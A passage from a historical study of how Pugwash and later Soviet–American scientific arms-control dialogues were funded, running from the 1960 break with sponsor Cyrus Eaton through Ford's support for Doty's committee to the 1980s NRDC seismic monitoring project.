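Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet members, replied that his colleagues were "exaggerating the importance of the matter". He said that there would have been no meetings without Eaton and that Soviet people thought highly of him. He thought an efficient press officer could correct any wrong impression. If "this business man exaggerates his role he should be stopped", but Topchiev saw no need to change the name or push Eaton out. Skobeltsyn added that the scientists also bent the truth, since they advertised conferences of scientists that sometimes included other people. A Harvard law professor, for example,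 had taken part in the first one.

The Soviet members had their own reasons for keeping Eaton. They faced no hostile press at home, and an American capitalist who paid for Pugwash was useful to Khrushchev as evidence that it wasn't a communist front. In the United States, Eaton's support made it look more like one. The proposal was still sensible and cheap, and the committee tried it by appointing Wayland Young, a British peer and journalist, as its press officer. Young spent three years correcting newspapers, but they went on confusing the two kinds of conference. One press officer was probably never going to be enough, because Eaton had a professional press office and a talent for being quoted, while the scientists removed anything controversial from their statements.

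The British and American members complained about Eaton but were not fully united against him. They feared his influence with newspapers and officials, and Cecil Powell warned against "any formal break". So the committee settled on smaller measures. It decided to have a history written, described in the minutes as a "true history of Pugwash", and to remove Royon as conference secretary. It also considered new names, including "The Russell–Einstein Union of Scientists", but put off the decision. Topchiev, as the host in Moscow, said it was impossible not to invite Eaton.

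Vladimir Pavlichenko, the translator who watched the Soviet delegation for the KGB, was to replace Royon for the Moscow conference. Some committee members knew whom he worked for, but he could be expected not to give interviews to the *Herald Tribune*. The choice suggests that the committee was more concerned about publicity than about his KGB ties.

### September and the public letter

Over the summer several Americans who had accepted invitations to Moscow withdrew. Rotblat postponed the conference again, until after the election, and on 10 September called a crisis meeting in London. Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had attended two Pugwash conferences, came in place of Rabinowitch. Everyone expected Wiesner to become Kennedy's science adviser if Kennedy won.

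Wiesner told Topchiev that American scientists were in a "politically embarrassing situation". They might be attacked at home for going to Moscow, or even for going to any Pugwash conference, because the Soviet government supported Pugwash so openly. He thought Eaton's presence would cast an "unfavorable spotlight" on the meeting. He also worried about the chemist Linus Pauling, who was then refusing to give a Senate subcommittee the names of people who had helped with his petition against nuclear tests, and about Khrushchev, who was due to speak at the United Nations. Wiesner said the Americans had been working for two years to get their government behind Pugwash, and that this now seemed possible.

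Topchiev had trouble understanding all this. When he tried to reassure the Americans that his country held Pugwash in the highest regard, he only alarmed them further. He eventually gave way and proposed strict rules himself. The invitation list would separate participants from honorary guests. Eaton had been thinking of bringing his wife, his press officer and Royon. The rules also barred anyone from publishing anything about the conference without asking the committee.

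Three days later United Press International reported from Cleveland that "his 'Pugwash Scientists Conference'" would next meet in Moscow. Eaton said it was going there because the State Department would not let Chinese physicists into the United States. Rabinowitch and the other two American members of the committee, the chemist Harrison Brown and the geneticist Bentley Glass, wrote to the newspapers. The full letter is in the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960).

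The three wrote that scientists, not Eaton, had initiated the conferences, and that an international committee planned and directed them. Eaton had been a generous host, "without attempting to influence the composition, program, and conclusions of the conferences". But he had come to play a controversial part in politics, and by relying on him alone the scientists risked appearing "in the wrong light". So they had sought most of the money for Kitzbühel elsewhere, asked him only for secretarial help at Baden, and declined even that for Moscow. In future he would be welcome as a guest but not as a sponsor or active participant. The three also corrected his story about the State Department. The committee had never looked into holding a conference in the United States, and the Soviets had offered Moscow because the first five had all taken place in the West.

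In September 1960 the scientists had every reason to mention any interference with the programme, but in the letter they thanked Eaton for not interfering. This in effect clears him of the charge that critics usually make against rich sponsors. The scientists broke with him because his reputation had become too damaging to them.

The letter went much further than the committee had agreed in June, when Powell had wanted to avoid a formal break. Only the Americans signed it. Sachse believes they could count on the silent consent of the Soviet members. That seems likely after the September meeting, though agreeing to new rules in Moscow is not quite the same as agreeing to a public letter in the *Washington Post*. Eaton told Russell on 14 November that the letter "purported to speak for all of the Pugwash scientists". According to BRACERS, he also named Wiesner and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist,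 as "active collaborators" who had kept their names off it. This claim rests only on Eaton's word, but what Wiesner had said in London makes it plausible in Wiesner's case.

Eaton did not answer the letter in public. A week after writing to Russell, he cabled that he and his wife would come to Moscow and had already told Topchiev, according to BRACERS. They went, and the Soviet hosts easily kept him quiet because they controlled the local press.

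### After Eaton

Eaton never regained his role as sponsor. Royon was bitter about her removal and two years later still spoke of "petty jealousies of some men of science". Pugwash's official list of participants from 1957 to 2007 includes important staff members, but not her.

The committee kept its meetings "private but not secret", a phrase its leaders had coined at Baden to fend off journalists. Participants met behind closed doors, and the committee continued to mail out the proceedings, but not to the press. A delegate could therefore tell his government what he had heard without the newspapers reporting it first. Eaton had broken this sort of rule in 1958 with his statement on Lac Beauport. The public learned little about Pugwash under the rule, and people who wanted to know more could still ask Eaton.

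The scientists failed to get rid of the name "Pugwash". Rabinowitch and his American colleagues argued that it scared off donors and compromised the enterprise in the United States. In their letter they promised to propose a new name in Moscow, but when the committee met there in November, Topchiev warned them not to raise the matter. There was also a reasonable argument for keeping the name, which the three Americans had conceded in the same letter. "Pugwash" had become widely known as the name of an independent gathering of scientists, and a new name would have had to earn that recognition again. Young tried to introduce "Conferences on Science and World Affairs", or COSWA. In 1962 the London conference adopted both names together and let each national group shorten them as it liked. The Americans dropped "Pugwash", while everyone else kept using it. *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963), a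 private report on the two 1962 conferences, still uses the word, but in quotation marks.

Rotblat's "true history", *Science and World Affairs*, came out in 1962. It began with the scientists who had protested against the bomb in the 1940s and went on through the hydrogen bomb and Russell's manifesto to the first conference. Rotblat introduced Eaton late, as one of several rich men who had offered money, and wrote that Eaton had promised to give it anonymously. He disavowed any connection with Eaton's own conferences at the lodge. In a later history he mentioned the Eatons as guests in Austria but left out Eaton's speech in Vienna.

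This tidying also affected Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped to organise the first conference. Twenty-three people took part, but the official count is twenty-two because Burhop had agreed with Rotblat and Russell to go uncounted so that the group would look more moderate. Edith Russell had asked for the true facts, and most of what Rotblat wrote was true, but he had chosen the facts with American readers in mind.

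### The Senate's view of the funder

In May 1961, eight months after the public letter, the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a study of the conferences. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash conferences, staff analysis* (1961) devotes twelve of its 139 pages to Eaton. FAS reprinted its fifteen conclusions, two of which concern him. The staff wrote that his money had made the conferences possible and that he had shown "strong and unconcealed sympathy for Soviet policies" as well as hostility to American ones. They also noted that the Soviet government had given flattering honours to him and to some of the American scientists.

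Little of this was factually wrong. The scientists had credited Eaton with making the first conferences possible, and he had accepted the Lenin Prize in front of 5,000 people. The staff listed his sympathies as evidence against the conferences, but did not accuse him in their conclusions of deciding anything at them. The letter could not undo the fact that he had paid in 1957. In June Senator Thomas Dodd, who had presided over the subcommittee's hearings on Pauling, denounced Pugwash on Cleveland television, and Eaton wrote indignantly to Russell, Powell and Rotblat about it, according to BRACERS. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) examined Soviet attempts to influence the meetings. Eaton had not sponsored one for years by then, so the suspicion did not depend on him.

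### Did the break open doors in Washington?

Kraft and Sachse describe gaining access to governments as the Pugwash leaders' main strategy, and Sachse argues in her own chapter that the break with Eaton served it. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow went to Moscow and soon afterwards became advisers to Kennedy. Wiesner got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had headed the Soviet experts at the Geneva test-ban talks in 1958. Other government advisers, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, attended conferences in 1961 and 1962. These contacts helped keep the idea of a test ban alive through the Berlin and Cuba crises, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a limited treaty in August 1963. Sachse argues that Pugwash could become such a channel only under the conditions the Americans had insisted on in the summer and autumn of 1960.

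Too much else happened in those months to give Eaton's departure the main credit, although the sequence is right. The committee had moved the conference to after the election, so delegates could no longer embarrass a candidate. Kennedy won and chose as advisers two men who already belonged to Pugwash, including Wiesner, who had joined while Eaton was paying for it. In 1958, after the Lac Beauport conference, which Eaton financed, Wiesner had reported to Eisenhower's science advisers, so Eaton's money had not kept Pugwash entirely out of the White House.

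Sachse also writes that Wiesner and Rostow made the first contact between the future administration and the Soviet government before Kennedy's election. If she means the Moscow conference, which opened at the end of November, the contact came after the election but before the inauguration. By then the Soviets had reasons unrelated to Eaton, the Americans' former patron, to be more interested in the Americans in Moscow.

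Her claim would be stronger if an adviser had refused invitations because of Eaton and then accepted one after the letter. The committee's notes, as she reports them, don't mention such a case. They show that Americans were worried about Moscow, Soviet praise and the campaign as well as Eaton. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, came to a conference when Kennedy was president, but the change of president could explain that equally well. The British government also stopped treating Pugwash as a communist front around this time, although Eaton was mainly an American problem.

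Her view has some support. When the Senate staff attacked Pugwash in 1961, they concentrated on Eaton and, after him, Russell, and were gentler with the scientists. A serving White House adviser could have found it hard to attend a conference that Eaton was paying for that year. Most likely, the election and the new president made it possible for officials to attend, and the break with Eaton made it somewhat safer for them to continue.

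The scientists gave up some of their freedom for this access. Rabinowitch had described the choice to Rotblat in May 1959. Pugwash could ignore doubts about its respectability if it wanted to rouse public opinion, but to carry messages between governments, "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable". He preferred to carry messages. For the private meetings he wanted men such as Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, and Frederick Seitz, a scientific adviser to NATO.

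The committee was already acting in this spirit in 1960. In June Topchiev asked it to send Pauling a message of support, but in September his colleagues still thought the message inappropriate and hoped Pauling would stay away from Moscow. The historian Paul Rubinson argues that scientists on both sides, some of them through Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of deterrence and put a comprehensive test ban out of reach. Even without accepting all of his argument, one can see the danger to Pugwash's independence. No government had become a sponsor, so by the strict test Pugwash was as independent as before. But the committee was now drawing up the guest list with Washington in mind, whereas Eaton had left the list alone. Rabinowitch thought the private meetings could do without certain people, including Harrison Brown. A year later, he and Brown both signed the letter against Eaton.

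## The Ford Foundation and Soviet–American scientific talks, 1960–1975

Early in 1960 the Ford Foundation, then the richest foundation in the United States, refused to support Pugwash or a conference that the scientists hoped to hold in India. When the Continuing Committee discussed its money troubles that June, it said Ford had refused because it considered Pugwash too political and had the impression that Eaton was already giving the scientists enough. The committee was a disappointed applicant, however, and was building a case against Eaton at the time, so it may have overstated his part in Ford's decision.

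Eaton's money was probably not the main obstacle, because the American Pugwash group seems to have had no substantial help from Ford until 1965, years after the public letter of September 1960 should have settled that concern. Ford was willing to support other Soviet–American talks. It helped to pay for the early Dartmouth Conferences, a series for public figures from the two countries, and in 1963 it began to fund a small committee under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had been at the first Pugwash conference. Its doubts were probably about Pugwash itself, which issued declarations and had enemies in the Senate. The scientists eventually met in India, at Udaipur in 1964. It is hard to tell whether Ford's money would have got them there sooner, because in 1960 they were also struggling to find enough Americans for Moscow.

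### The American group's accounts

Rubinson writes in *Pugwash literature review* (2019) that historians have paid less attention to Pugwash's funding than to most other aspects of it. His figures for the American group, which Karnofsky quotes, help explain why it was heading for a $9,000 shortfall in October 1965. By then it had taken in almost $27,800 that year, more than in all of 1964, and had spent about $15,400 of it.

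The shortfall did not come from falling income. Money already spent and expected bills totaled nearly $42,000, so the group was finally approaching the $50,000 budget its leaders had wanted in 1963. Ford's support arrived at about this time and at one point was about $20,000 a year. By the end of March 1966 the group had $45,000 in hand.

Until then the American group, like Pugwash as a whole, could not count on having money for fares, staff or office space from one year to the next. Ford's $20,000 nearly equalled the group's income for 1964, so the Americans again relied heavily on a single sponsor. Their earlier sponsor had given interviews about Khrushchev, which Ford did not do. The group's funding was still not settled in September 1968, when the chemist Franklin Long was writing to the physicist Bernard Feld, who ran the American group, about another request to Ford.

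### Doty's committee

Ford funded Soviet–American arms talks mainly through a smaller body. Leo Szilard had suggested something of the kind at Lac Beauport in 1958, and he was still corresponding with Aleksandr Topchiev about it two years later. In September 1960, Szilard and William Foster exchanged letters about informal talks between American and Soviet scientists, which Szilard expected others to arrange (Szilard and Foster, 1960). Foster was then a vice president of the Olin Mathieson chemical company, and the following year he became the first director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

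The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, took up the idea in 1961. It set up the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, which members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, or SADS. The catalogue of the committee's papers, the Academy's *RG XXI-B*, lists Richard Leghorn and Donald Brennan as early chairmen. Doty took over in 1963, the year Ford's money arrived, and remained chairman until the committee ended. That June he went to Moscow with Marshall Shulman, a specialist on the Soviet Union. Their Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

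The American Academy administered the grant, reported to Ford on the committee's activities every year or two, and kept the accounts, including telephone bills. Ford extended the grant several times. The catalogue lists the reports and budgets without sums, so the grant cannot be compared with what Ford gave Pugwash. In an interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995* (1995), the arms control writer Jeremy Stone recalled that Doty's group had offered him $1,000 to present a paper in 1964. The offer is a small clue to the group's relative funding, since American Pugwash's income for that whole year was only about $21,000.

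The first meeting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964, after a plan to meet in January fell through. The participants spoke off the record about international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. Stone recalled that the Americans included Henry Kissinger, Shulman and Jerome Wiesner, and called the meeting "a kind of bilateral Pugwash".

A second meeting was planned for Moscow in 1965 but probably never happened. The historical note in the catalogue dates it to 29 March, but the same catalogue lists a memo of that date about preparing for Moscow, and the committee was still exchanging cables about the visit at the end of May. When the two sides met in December 1967, Doty regretted that they had been out of close contact for about three years. For more than two years, the committee had dealt with West Europeans and Indians instead, and had left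 conversation with the Russians largely to Pugwash, which Soviet scientists found easier to attend. Ford had once turned Pugwash down and was paying SADS to hold these talks.

The Soviet–American talks were closely connected to Pugwash. The American Academy also housed the American Pugwash committee, and Feld wrote to that committee on Academy letterhead (*Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR*, 1969). Before the Moscow talks, Doty (1967) hurried to finish his questions for Millionshchikov on 7 December because Feld was leaving that night and could take them. Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, under whose auspices the 1967 meeting took place. In 1969 the Americans held their next talks in Moscow straight after a Pugwash conference at Sochi.

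SADS involved much the same scientists as Pugwash but was easier for Ford to manage. Its meetings were small, it had no national groups to satisfy, and it published no declarations that a senator could quote. It also kept mostly to weapons, whereas the papers for the Pugwash conference at Sochi include questions about pollution, the exhaustion of natural fuels and international electricity grids.

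The catalogue lists nine Soviet–American meetings between 1964 and 1975 as certain, three in Cambridge and six in Moscow. The meetings continued during the Vietnam War and after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, although the two sides did not meet formally again until fourteen months after the invasion.

### Missile defence in Moscow

The meeting of 28 to 30 December 1967 is the best documented. Seven Americans met ten Soviet participants in Moscow's House of Scientists, while nine Soviet observers came and went at the back without speaking. According to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, the observers included a colonel general from the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel. One of the ten Soviet participants, Aleksandr Shchukin, was a lieutenant general and a deputy head of the commission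 that oversaw Soviet arms production. The presence of these military and security officials suggests that the Soviet government took the talks seriously.

In *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of the meeting, Doty begins with deterrence. Each country felt reasonably safe as long as it could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker, and neither could disarm the other by striking first. In the early 1960s this had seemed stable because additional missiles would overwhelm any defence. By 1967 both governments had decided to build anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, and engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile. Planners on each side would assume the worst about the other's programme and overreact, leaving both countries with more weapons and less security.

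Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how a defence could cause this even if it was meant for somebody else. The planned American system, with few radars and interceptors, might stop a handful of Chinese missiles but would be useless against a Soviet attack. Even so, each side's ABM work encouraged the other to develop ways of getting through, such as multiple warheads. Because these also did more damage than single warheads, an opponent might take them for preparations for a first strike. George Rathjens, another American, said this was already happening, and that the multiple warheads for the new Poseidon missile were a response to Soviet defences. Shchukin disagreed that ABM had led to multiple warheads.

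Wiesner had once favoured cutting each side to between 100 and 200 missiles, but he now pointed out that defences would be most dangerous at such low numbers. A defence that could stop fifty missiles would make little difference to a force of 1,000, but it would cancel a third of a force of 150, and its owner would then want more missiles. A defence might be reassuring only if both countries gave up all their missiles under inspection, since it could then stop the few that either had hidden. Governments therefore had to limit defensive and offensive weapons together.

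The Soviet participants were pleased with this. The historian Vladimir Khvostov called it new and very different from what the Americans had said at Udaipur. He added that Soviet proposals had always dealt with both kinds of weapon and asked what was wrong with them. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why the Americans praised their own missile submarines as safe from attack but worried about Soviet missiles on trucks or trains. Rathjens answered that you could count submarines while they were being built. Wiesner compared a plant for mobile missiles to a sausage factory, because nobody outside could be sure how many it had produced.

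Kissinger heard this discussion as a Harvard professor and White House consultant. By 1972 he was President Nixon's national security adviser, and the two governments had signed a treaty restricting ABM systems. In a briefing for Congress that June, quoted by the National Security Archive, he defended the treaty with the same reasoning, saying that limiting defences reduces the incentive to build offensive weapons.

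That doesn't prove the scientists brought about the treaty. American specialists had worked out the argument before the meeting, and officials in Washington already wanted to discuss both kinds of weapon with Moscow. SADS could give the specialists a chance to explain the argument at length to influential Soviet scientists and soldiers and hear their objections. According to the review Karnofsky quotes, people closely involved in the treaty negotiations later credited Pugwash. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, also point to research on its part in preparing the treaty, but warn that secrecy and closed archives make its influence hard to judge. Since the Soviet hosts treated the 1967 talks as a Pugwash event, some of the credit given to Pugwash may belong to the group Ford funded.

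### Three million dollars for Harvard

Millionshchikov died in May 1973, and the meeting planned for that summer did not take place until February 1974. The physicist M. A. Markov replaced him, and the two sides met twice more, in February and August 1975. After that the Ford grant ran out and the committee stopped.

By then Ford had turned from funding meetings to funding training. In March 1973 its board set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received $3 million of this for a new Center for Science and International Affairs, with Doty as its director. Harvard's grant was 150 times what Ford had once paid American Pugwash each year, or more than 100 times after adjusting for inflation. The center supported eleven research fellows in its first year, twenty-one in its second, and more than 400 over the next quarter of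 a century.

Doty and Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, worried that nobody would replace the people who understood arms control, most of whom had learned it during or just after the Second World War. According to a story still told at the center, the two sketched the idea on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen. Steven Miller, who spent decades there and collected the early documents, says only that the story might be true. He is more certain that Bundy made the program a personal priority and bypassed Ford's usual procedures.

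Doty seems to have hoped for both the center and the dialogue. Papers from 1973 and 1974 concern a Program for Science and International Affairs that would have continued the committee's work within the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which describes the program only as an attempt. A 1973 file on renewing the grant is labelled "Terminal Group", perhaps a slip for "terminal grant", in which case Ford had given two years' notice. No sign of a quarrel has come to light. The foundation had found another way to serve the same purpose, one that produced graduates every year and did not depend on replies from the Soviet Academy.

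The center also lasted much better. Ford later gave it an endowment, and it still exists as the Belfer Center, named after a family that endowed it again in 1997. Ford's endowment at Cornell worked less well. Its 1978 terms required the university to add at least $30,000 a year to the fund's income. People in Cornell's Peace Studies Program say the university never paid, though it provided some office space and administrative help.

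SADS had no endowment and ended when its grant ran out. Some members kept in touch with their Soviet colleagues by other means. *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control* (The Harvard Crimson, 1982) reported that Doty was back in Moscow that year for a three-day arms control conference, in a twelve-member delegation organised by the National Academy of Sciences.

### Bundy, Doty and Washington

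Ford's grantees and officials knew one another well. Bundy had been a dean at Harvard before becoming Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961, and he ran Ford from 1966 to 1979. Doty had advised Eisenhower on disarmament in 1960 and sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. Wiesner had been Kennedy's science adviser. Long had been an assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and in 1967 he was still on the science committee. The economist Carl Kaysen, another Kennedy adviser, and two members of the committee spoke with Millionshchikov in April 1967.

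These connections cannot explain everything. When Ford first gave the committee money in 1963, Bundy was in the White House, where he had opposed Szilard's attempts at informal talks with Soviet scientists. He may have changed his mind about such talks, or simply have trusted Doty more than Szilard, who was brilliant but hard for governments to manage. His change of job may also have mattered, because a foundation president has much less reason than a national security adviser to fear that private citizens will confuse the other side.

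The connections are more obvious in the 1973 grants. Ford's first four went to Harvard, Cornell, MIT and an institute in Geneva. Six of the seven Americans in Moscow in 1967 had come from those three universities. They were well qualified, and few other universities had comparable people, but people outside the circle had little opportunity to show they could do the work.

SADS still did well by the definition of independence used here. There is no evidence in its catalogue or the 1967 record that Ford chose the participants or the topics. The two delegations settled the agenda between themselves in Moscow. The Soviet side said it accepted the American proposal but then read out a rather different list that included Vietnam, and the Americans agreed to it.

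Doty's group paid closer attention to their own government. They went to Washington for briefings before meetings with West Europeans and Indians as well as Russians. On 5 December 1967, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), they met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency. Nearly everyone in the group thought the trip to Moscow would be most useful if it brought the Soviet government into official talks. A month earlier, an official at the National Security Council (1967) had received a report of the Soviet invitation and wondered whether it was "a fishing expedition". In Moscow, Doty said that his group's views were close to the Administration's, but that its members spoke as individuals.

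For the participants, this closeness made the exercise worthwhile. Soviet delegates wanted to know what Washington would accept, and seven private citizens without contacts could not have told them. The Americans could also pass what they heard to people who could use it. Ford's name helped as well, because a committee of former presidential advisers with Ford money was much harder to portray as a communist front than Eaton's guests were. But Kraft and colleagues note that critics still portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet policy. Americans who believed that their country could win an arms race also opposed the talks, regardless of who paid for them.

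Other critics say this respectability narrowed the discussion. In their view, foundations supported arms control, in which the two governments agree on how many weapons to keep, and gave little thought to eliminating them. The 1967 record provides some evidence for this. Early in his opening remarks, Doty dismissed "general and complete disarmament" as a slogan that had not helped. When Khvostov asked about the Soviet disarmament proposals of 1964, Doty called them irrelevant to 1968. Kapitsa described the Vietnam war as a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov said all the Soviet participants felt the same. Doty had already told them that the American group did its best work on Vietnam at home and could do very little about it in Moscow.

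But Doty's objections to the Soviet proposals were practical. The proposals were vague about how many missiles each side should keep along the way, and China had become a nuclear power in 1964. Ford's grantees were also less obedient than the criticism implies. Nixon refused to appoint Long to head the National Science Foundation after learning that he opposed missile defences. In 1972, scholars in Long's Peace Studies Program at Cornell published a critical study of American bombing in Indochina, and Ford gave the program $400,000 the next year. Ford evidently tolerated disagreement with particular policies, but it was less likely to fund people who rejected deterrence altogether.

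Stanford University also received a Ford grant for arms control. Its *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, for 1976–77, opens with a survey of opinions on the subject, including those of people who see weapons as evil in themselves and "grudgingly accept arms limitations" on the way to general disarmament. The word "grudgingly" may reflect the view of someone who did not believe in disarmament.

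The critics' strongest evidence is the growth of the arsenals. The 1972 treaty restricted defences, and a separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but neither limited how many warheads a missile could carry. Both sides kept adding warheads through the 1970s, until they had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Doty's group had seen the problem in 1967, before the new missiles were in service, and had explained it to people close to both governments. A more radical group might have demanded deeper cuts, but it would have found it harder to get a first deputy defence minister to sit in and listen.

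## Carnegie, MacArthur and the scientific projects of the 1980s

When Ford's grant to Doty's committee ran out in 1975, private talks on nuclear weapons did not seem urgent. The American and Soviet governments were talking, and under President Carter they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Carter broke off those negotiations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, did not resume them. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe. During these years several foundations that had done little about nuclear weapons began to spend heavily on them.

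### New programmes in New York and Chicago

Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1982* (1982) still described the foundation's main interests as education and certain aspects of public affairs. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who had served on its board, became president in 1983 and started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Hamburg's *A Perspective on Carnegie Corporation's Program 1983-1997* (1996) explains that he approached war as he approached child health, by trying to prevent "rotten outcomes". Researchers would first work out how a nuclear war might begin, especially by accident, and then look for ways to block each path. Hamburg assumed only that the United States and the Soviet Union could both see the danger of repeating the Cuban missile crisis, not that they would become friendlier or give up many weapons.

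The first large grants went to universities and research institutes. Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1987* (1987) lists $1.35 million over three years for Stanford University and $1 million over two years for the RAND Corporation. The programme's grants that year came to at least $4.9 million. Carnegie could afford this because its assets had more than doubled in five years, from $381 million to $807 million.

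Carnegie's charter made it awkward for the foundation to sponsor a dialogue with Soviet scientists. Carnegie had to spend its income in the United States, except for about 7.5 per cent that it could use in certain Commonwealth countries. It could pay an American organisation to work with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but it had no obvious way to make a grant to the Academy itself.

The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago began funding work on peace and security in 1984. Its first programme director was Ruth Adams, a longtime editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* who had been at the first Pugwash conference. In seven years she helped give away $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000 each. They ranged from Harvard to Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Some of the physicists MacArthur supported also campaigned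 against Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. The foundation was large enough that its grants could transform a small field, and so its later withdrawals would hurt that field.

Smaller foundations moved in the same direction. In June 1983 the trustees of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund (1988) reorganised most of its grants around global interdependence, with security as one of two components. The fund paid out just under $8 million for all purposes in 1988.

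Most of this money paid for Americans to study the problem, and very little paid for them to meet Soviet scientists. Hamburg encouraged his grantees to work with Soviet counterparts, and many did after Gorbachev took power in 1985. But the seismic project described below, the most famous private scientific venture of the decade, received at most about a twentieth of what Carnegie's nuclear programme awarded in 1987.

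### The academies' committee

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which began regular meetings with a group from the Soviet Academy the following year. CISAC continued the work of Doty's committee, which had stopped, and both Carnegie and MacArthur supported it. In 1987 Carnegie also gave the National Academy $421,000 for a separate committee, which applied the behavioural and social sciences to preventing nuclear war and was looking for its own Soviet counterparts.

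CISAC met its Soviet colleagues in private and did not publish what they said, so it is hard to trace a particular result to it. It did solve the funding problem that had ended Doty's committee. The National Academy is a permanent institution with a congressional charter and many sources of income, so a dialogue inside it can continue after one grant expires. CISAC kept meeting Russian scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. It was also hard to attack as a front for anyone, since the National Academy's main job is to advise the American government. This closeness to government probably made it less suitable for a project the president opposed.

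### Seismometers for Kazakhstan

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group based in New York, was better known for suing the government. Its physicist Thomas Cochran had spent ten years fighting a plan for a plutonium-fuelled reactor. In the early 1980s he wanted to work on nuclear weapons but thought nobody would listen to an environmentalist. So he and the analyst William Arkin compiled a reference book on the American arsenal, with money from Ford. McGeorge Bundy, who had since left Ford, praised it in the *New York Times Book Review*. Cochran says in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) that this "put us on the map" and brought in money for more volumes.

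Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 and challenged Reagan to join him. The administration called the offer propaganda and said that nobody could verify a halt. Cochran already had an idea that might make verification possible. While trying to count secret American tests, he had realised that seismometers on land around the Nevada Test Site could pick up even small ones. But he expected that no foundation would pay to monitor only the United States, because it would look like a favour to Moscow. A colleague suggested monitoring both countries, and the plan became a joint project before Cochran had sought any funding.

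Cochran needed several attempts to reach the right person in Moscow. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but a Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted on adding a call for Reagan to stop testing, which ruined the idea. Cochran then telephoned Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. Stone invited him to a meeting with a Soviet delegation in Virginia, where he met Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who was about to visit Moscow. Von Hippel spoke to Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, and Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop on verifying a test ban.

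Cochran presented his plan at the workshop on 22 May. Six days later Velikhov told the Americans to draft an agreement with his staff that afternoon and sign it that evening. Adrian DeWind, the lawyer who chaired NRDC's board, signed for the American side. Under the agreement, each country would have three seismic stations around its main test site, run by scientists from both countries.

Velikhov was taking a risk. Cochran said in a talk the next year, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), that Velikhov had his government's approval for the basic idea by the day of the signing. In 2026 Cochran said that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. Both accounts may be true. When the American team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, officials told them they could not go to the test site. Cochran and a Soviet academician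 settled the matter by agreeing in a memorandum that the project could succeed without recording nuclear tests. The first station started work on 9 July at Karkaralinsk, nearly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, and two more followed by the end of August.

Velikhov had given NRDC only a month to come back with a team, so it needed money quickly. By luck, a group of funders was meeting in New York when Cochran and DeWind returned from Moscow. As Cochran remembers it, they explained what they had signed and left with half a million dollars from each of three foundations. In 1987 he had given a lower figure, about $1 million in three weeks. The 1987 figure is probably more accurate, since he gave it within a year of the events, but by either account NRDC had raised more in a month than American Pugwash had handled in most decades.

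*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), an article by the scientists involved, lists the main funders as MacArthur, Carnegie, the Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia Foundation and an anonymous donor. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost to NRDC at $2.4 million. Carnegie contributed in 1986 and renewed its support in 1987 with $250,000 for one year, about a tenth of that first-year cost.

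Others contributed in kind. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments, until NRDC could replace them with better ones costing more than $600,000. The Soviet side drilled boreholes up to 100 metres deep, built vaults and brought in power lines. Cochran still called the project the largest privately funded scientific exchange ever between the two countries.

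The project had too many funders for any one of them to dominate it, and there is no sign that any tried. The seismologist Charles Archambeau recruited the American team, and the scientists chose the sites with their Soviet colleagues.

### What the instruments showed

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, as an earthquake does. To verify a test ban, seismologists have to detect small explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes and mining blasts. The hardest case is a test in a large underground cavern, because the empty space muffles the explosion and a distant station may miss it. This technique is called decoupling. Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated that 40 stations sensitive to high frequencies, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton even if the Soviets used caverns. Their calculation assumed that Soviet ground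 was quiet enough and carried high-frequency waves well, which Western seismologists had never been able to check near the test site.

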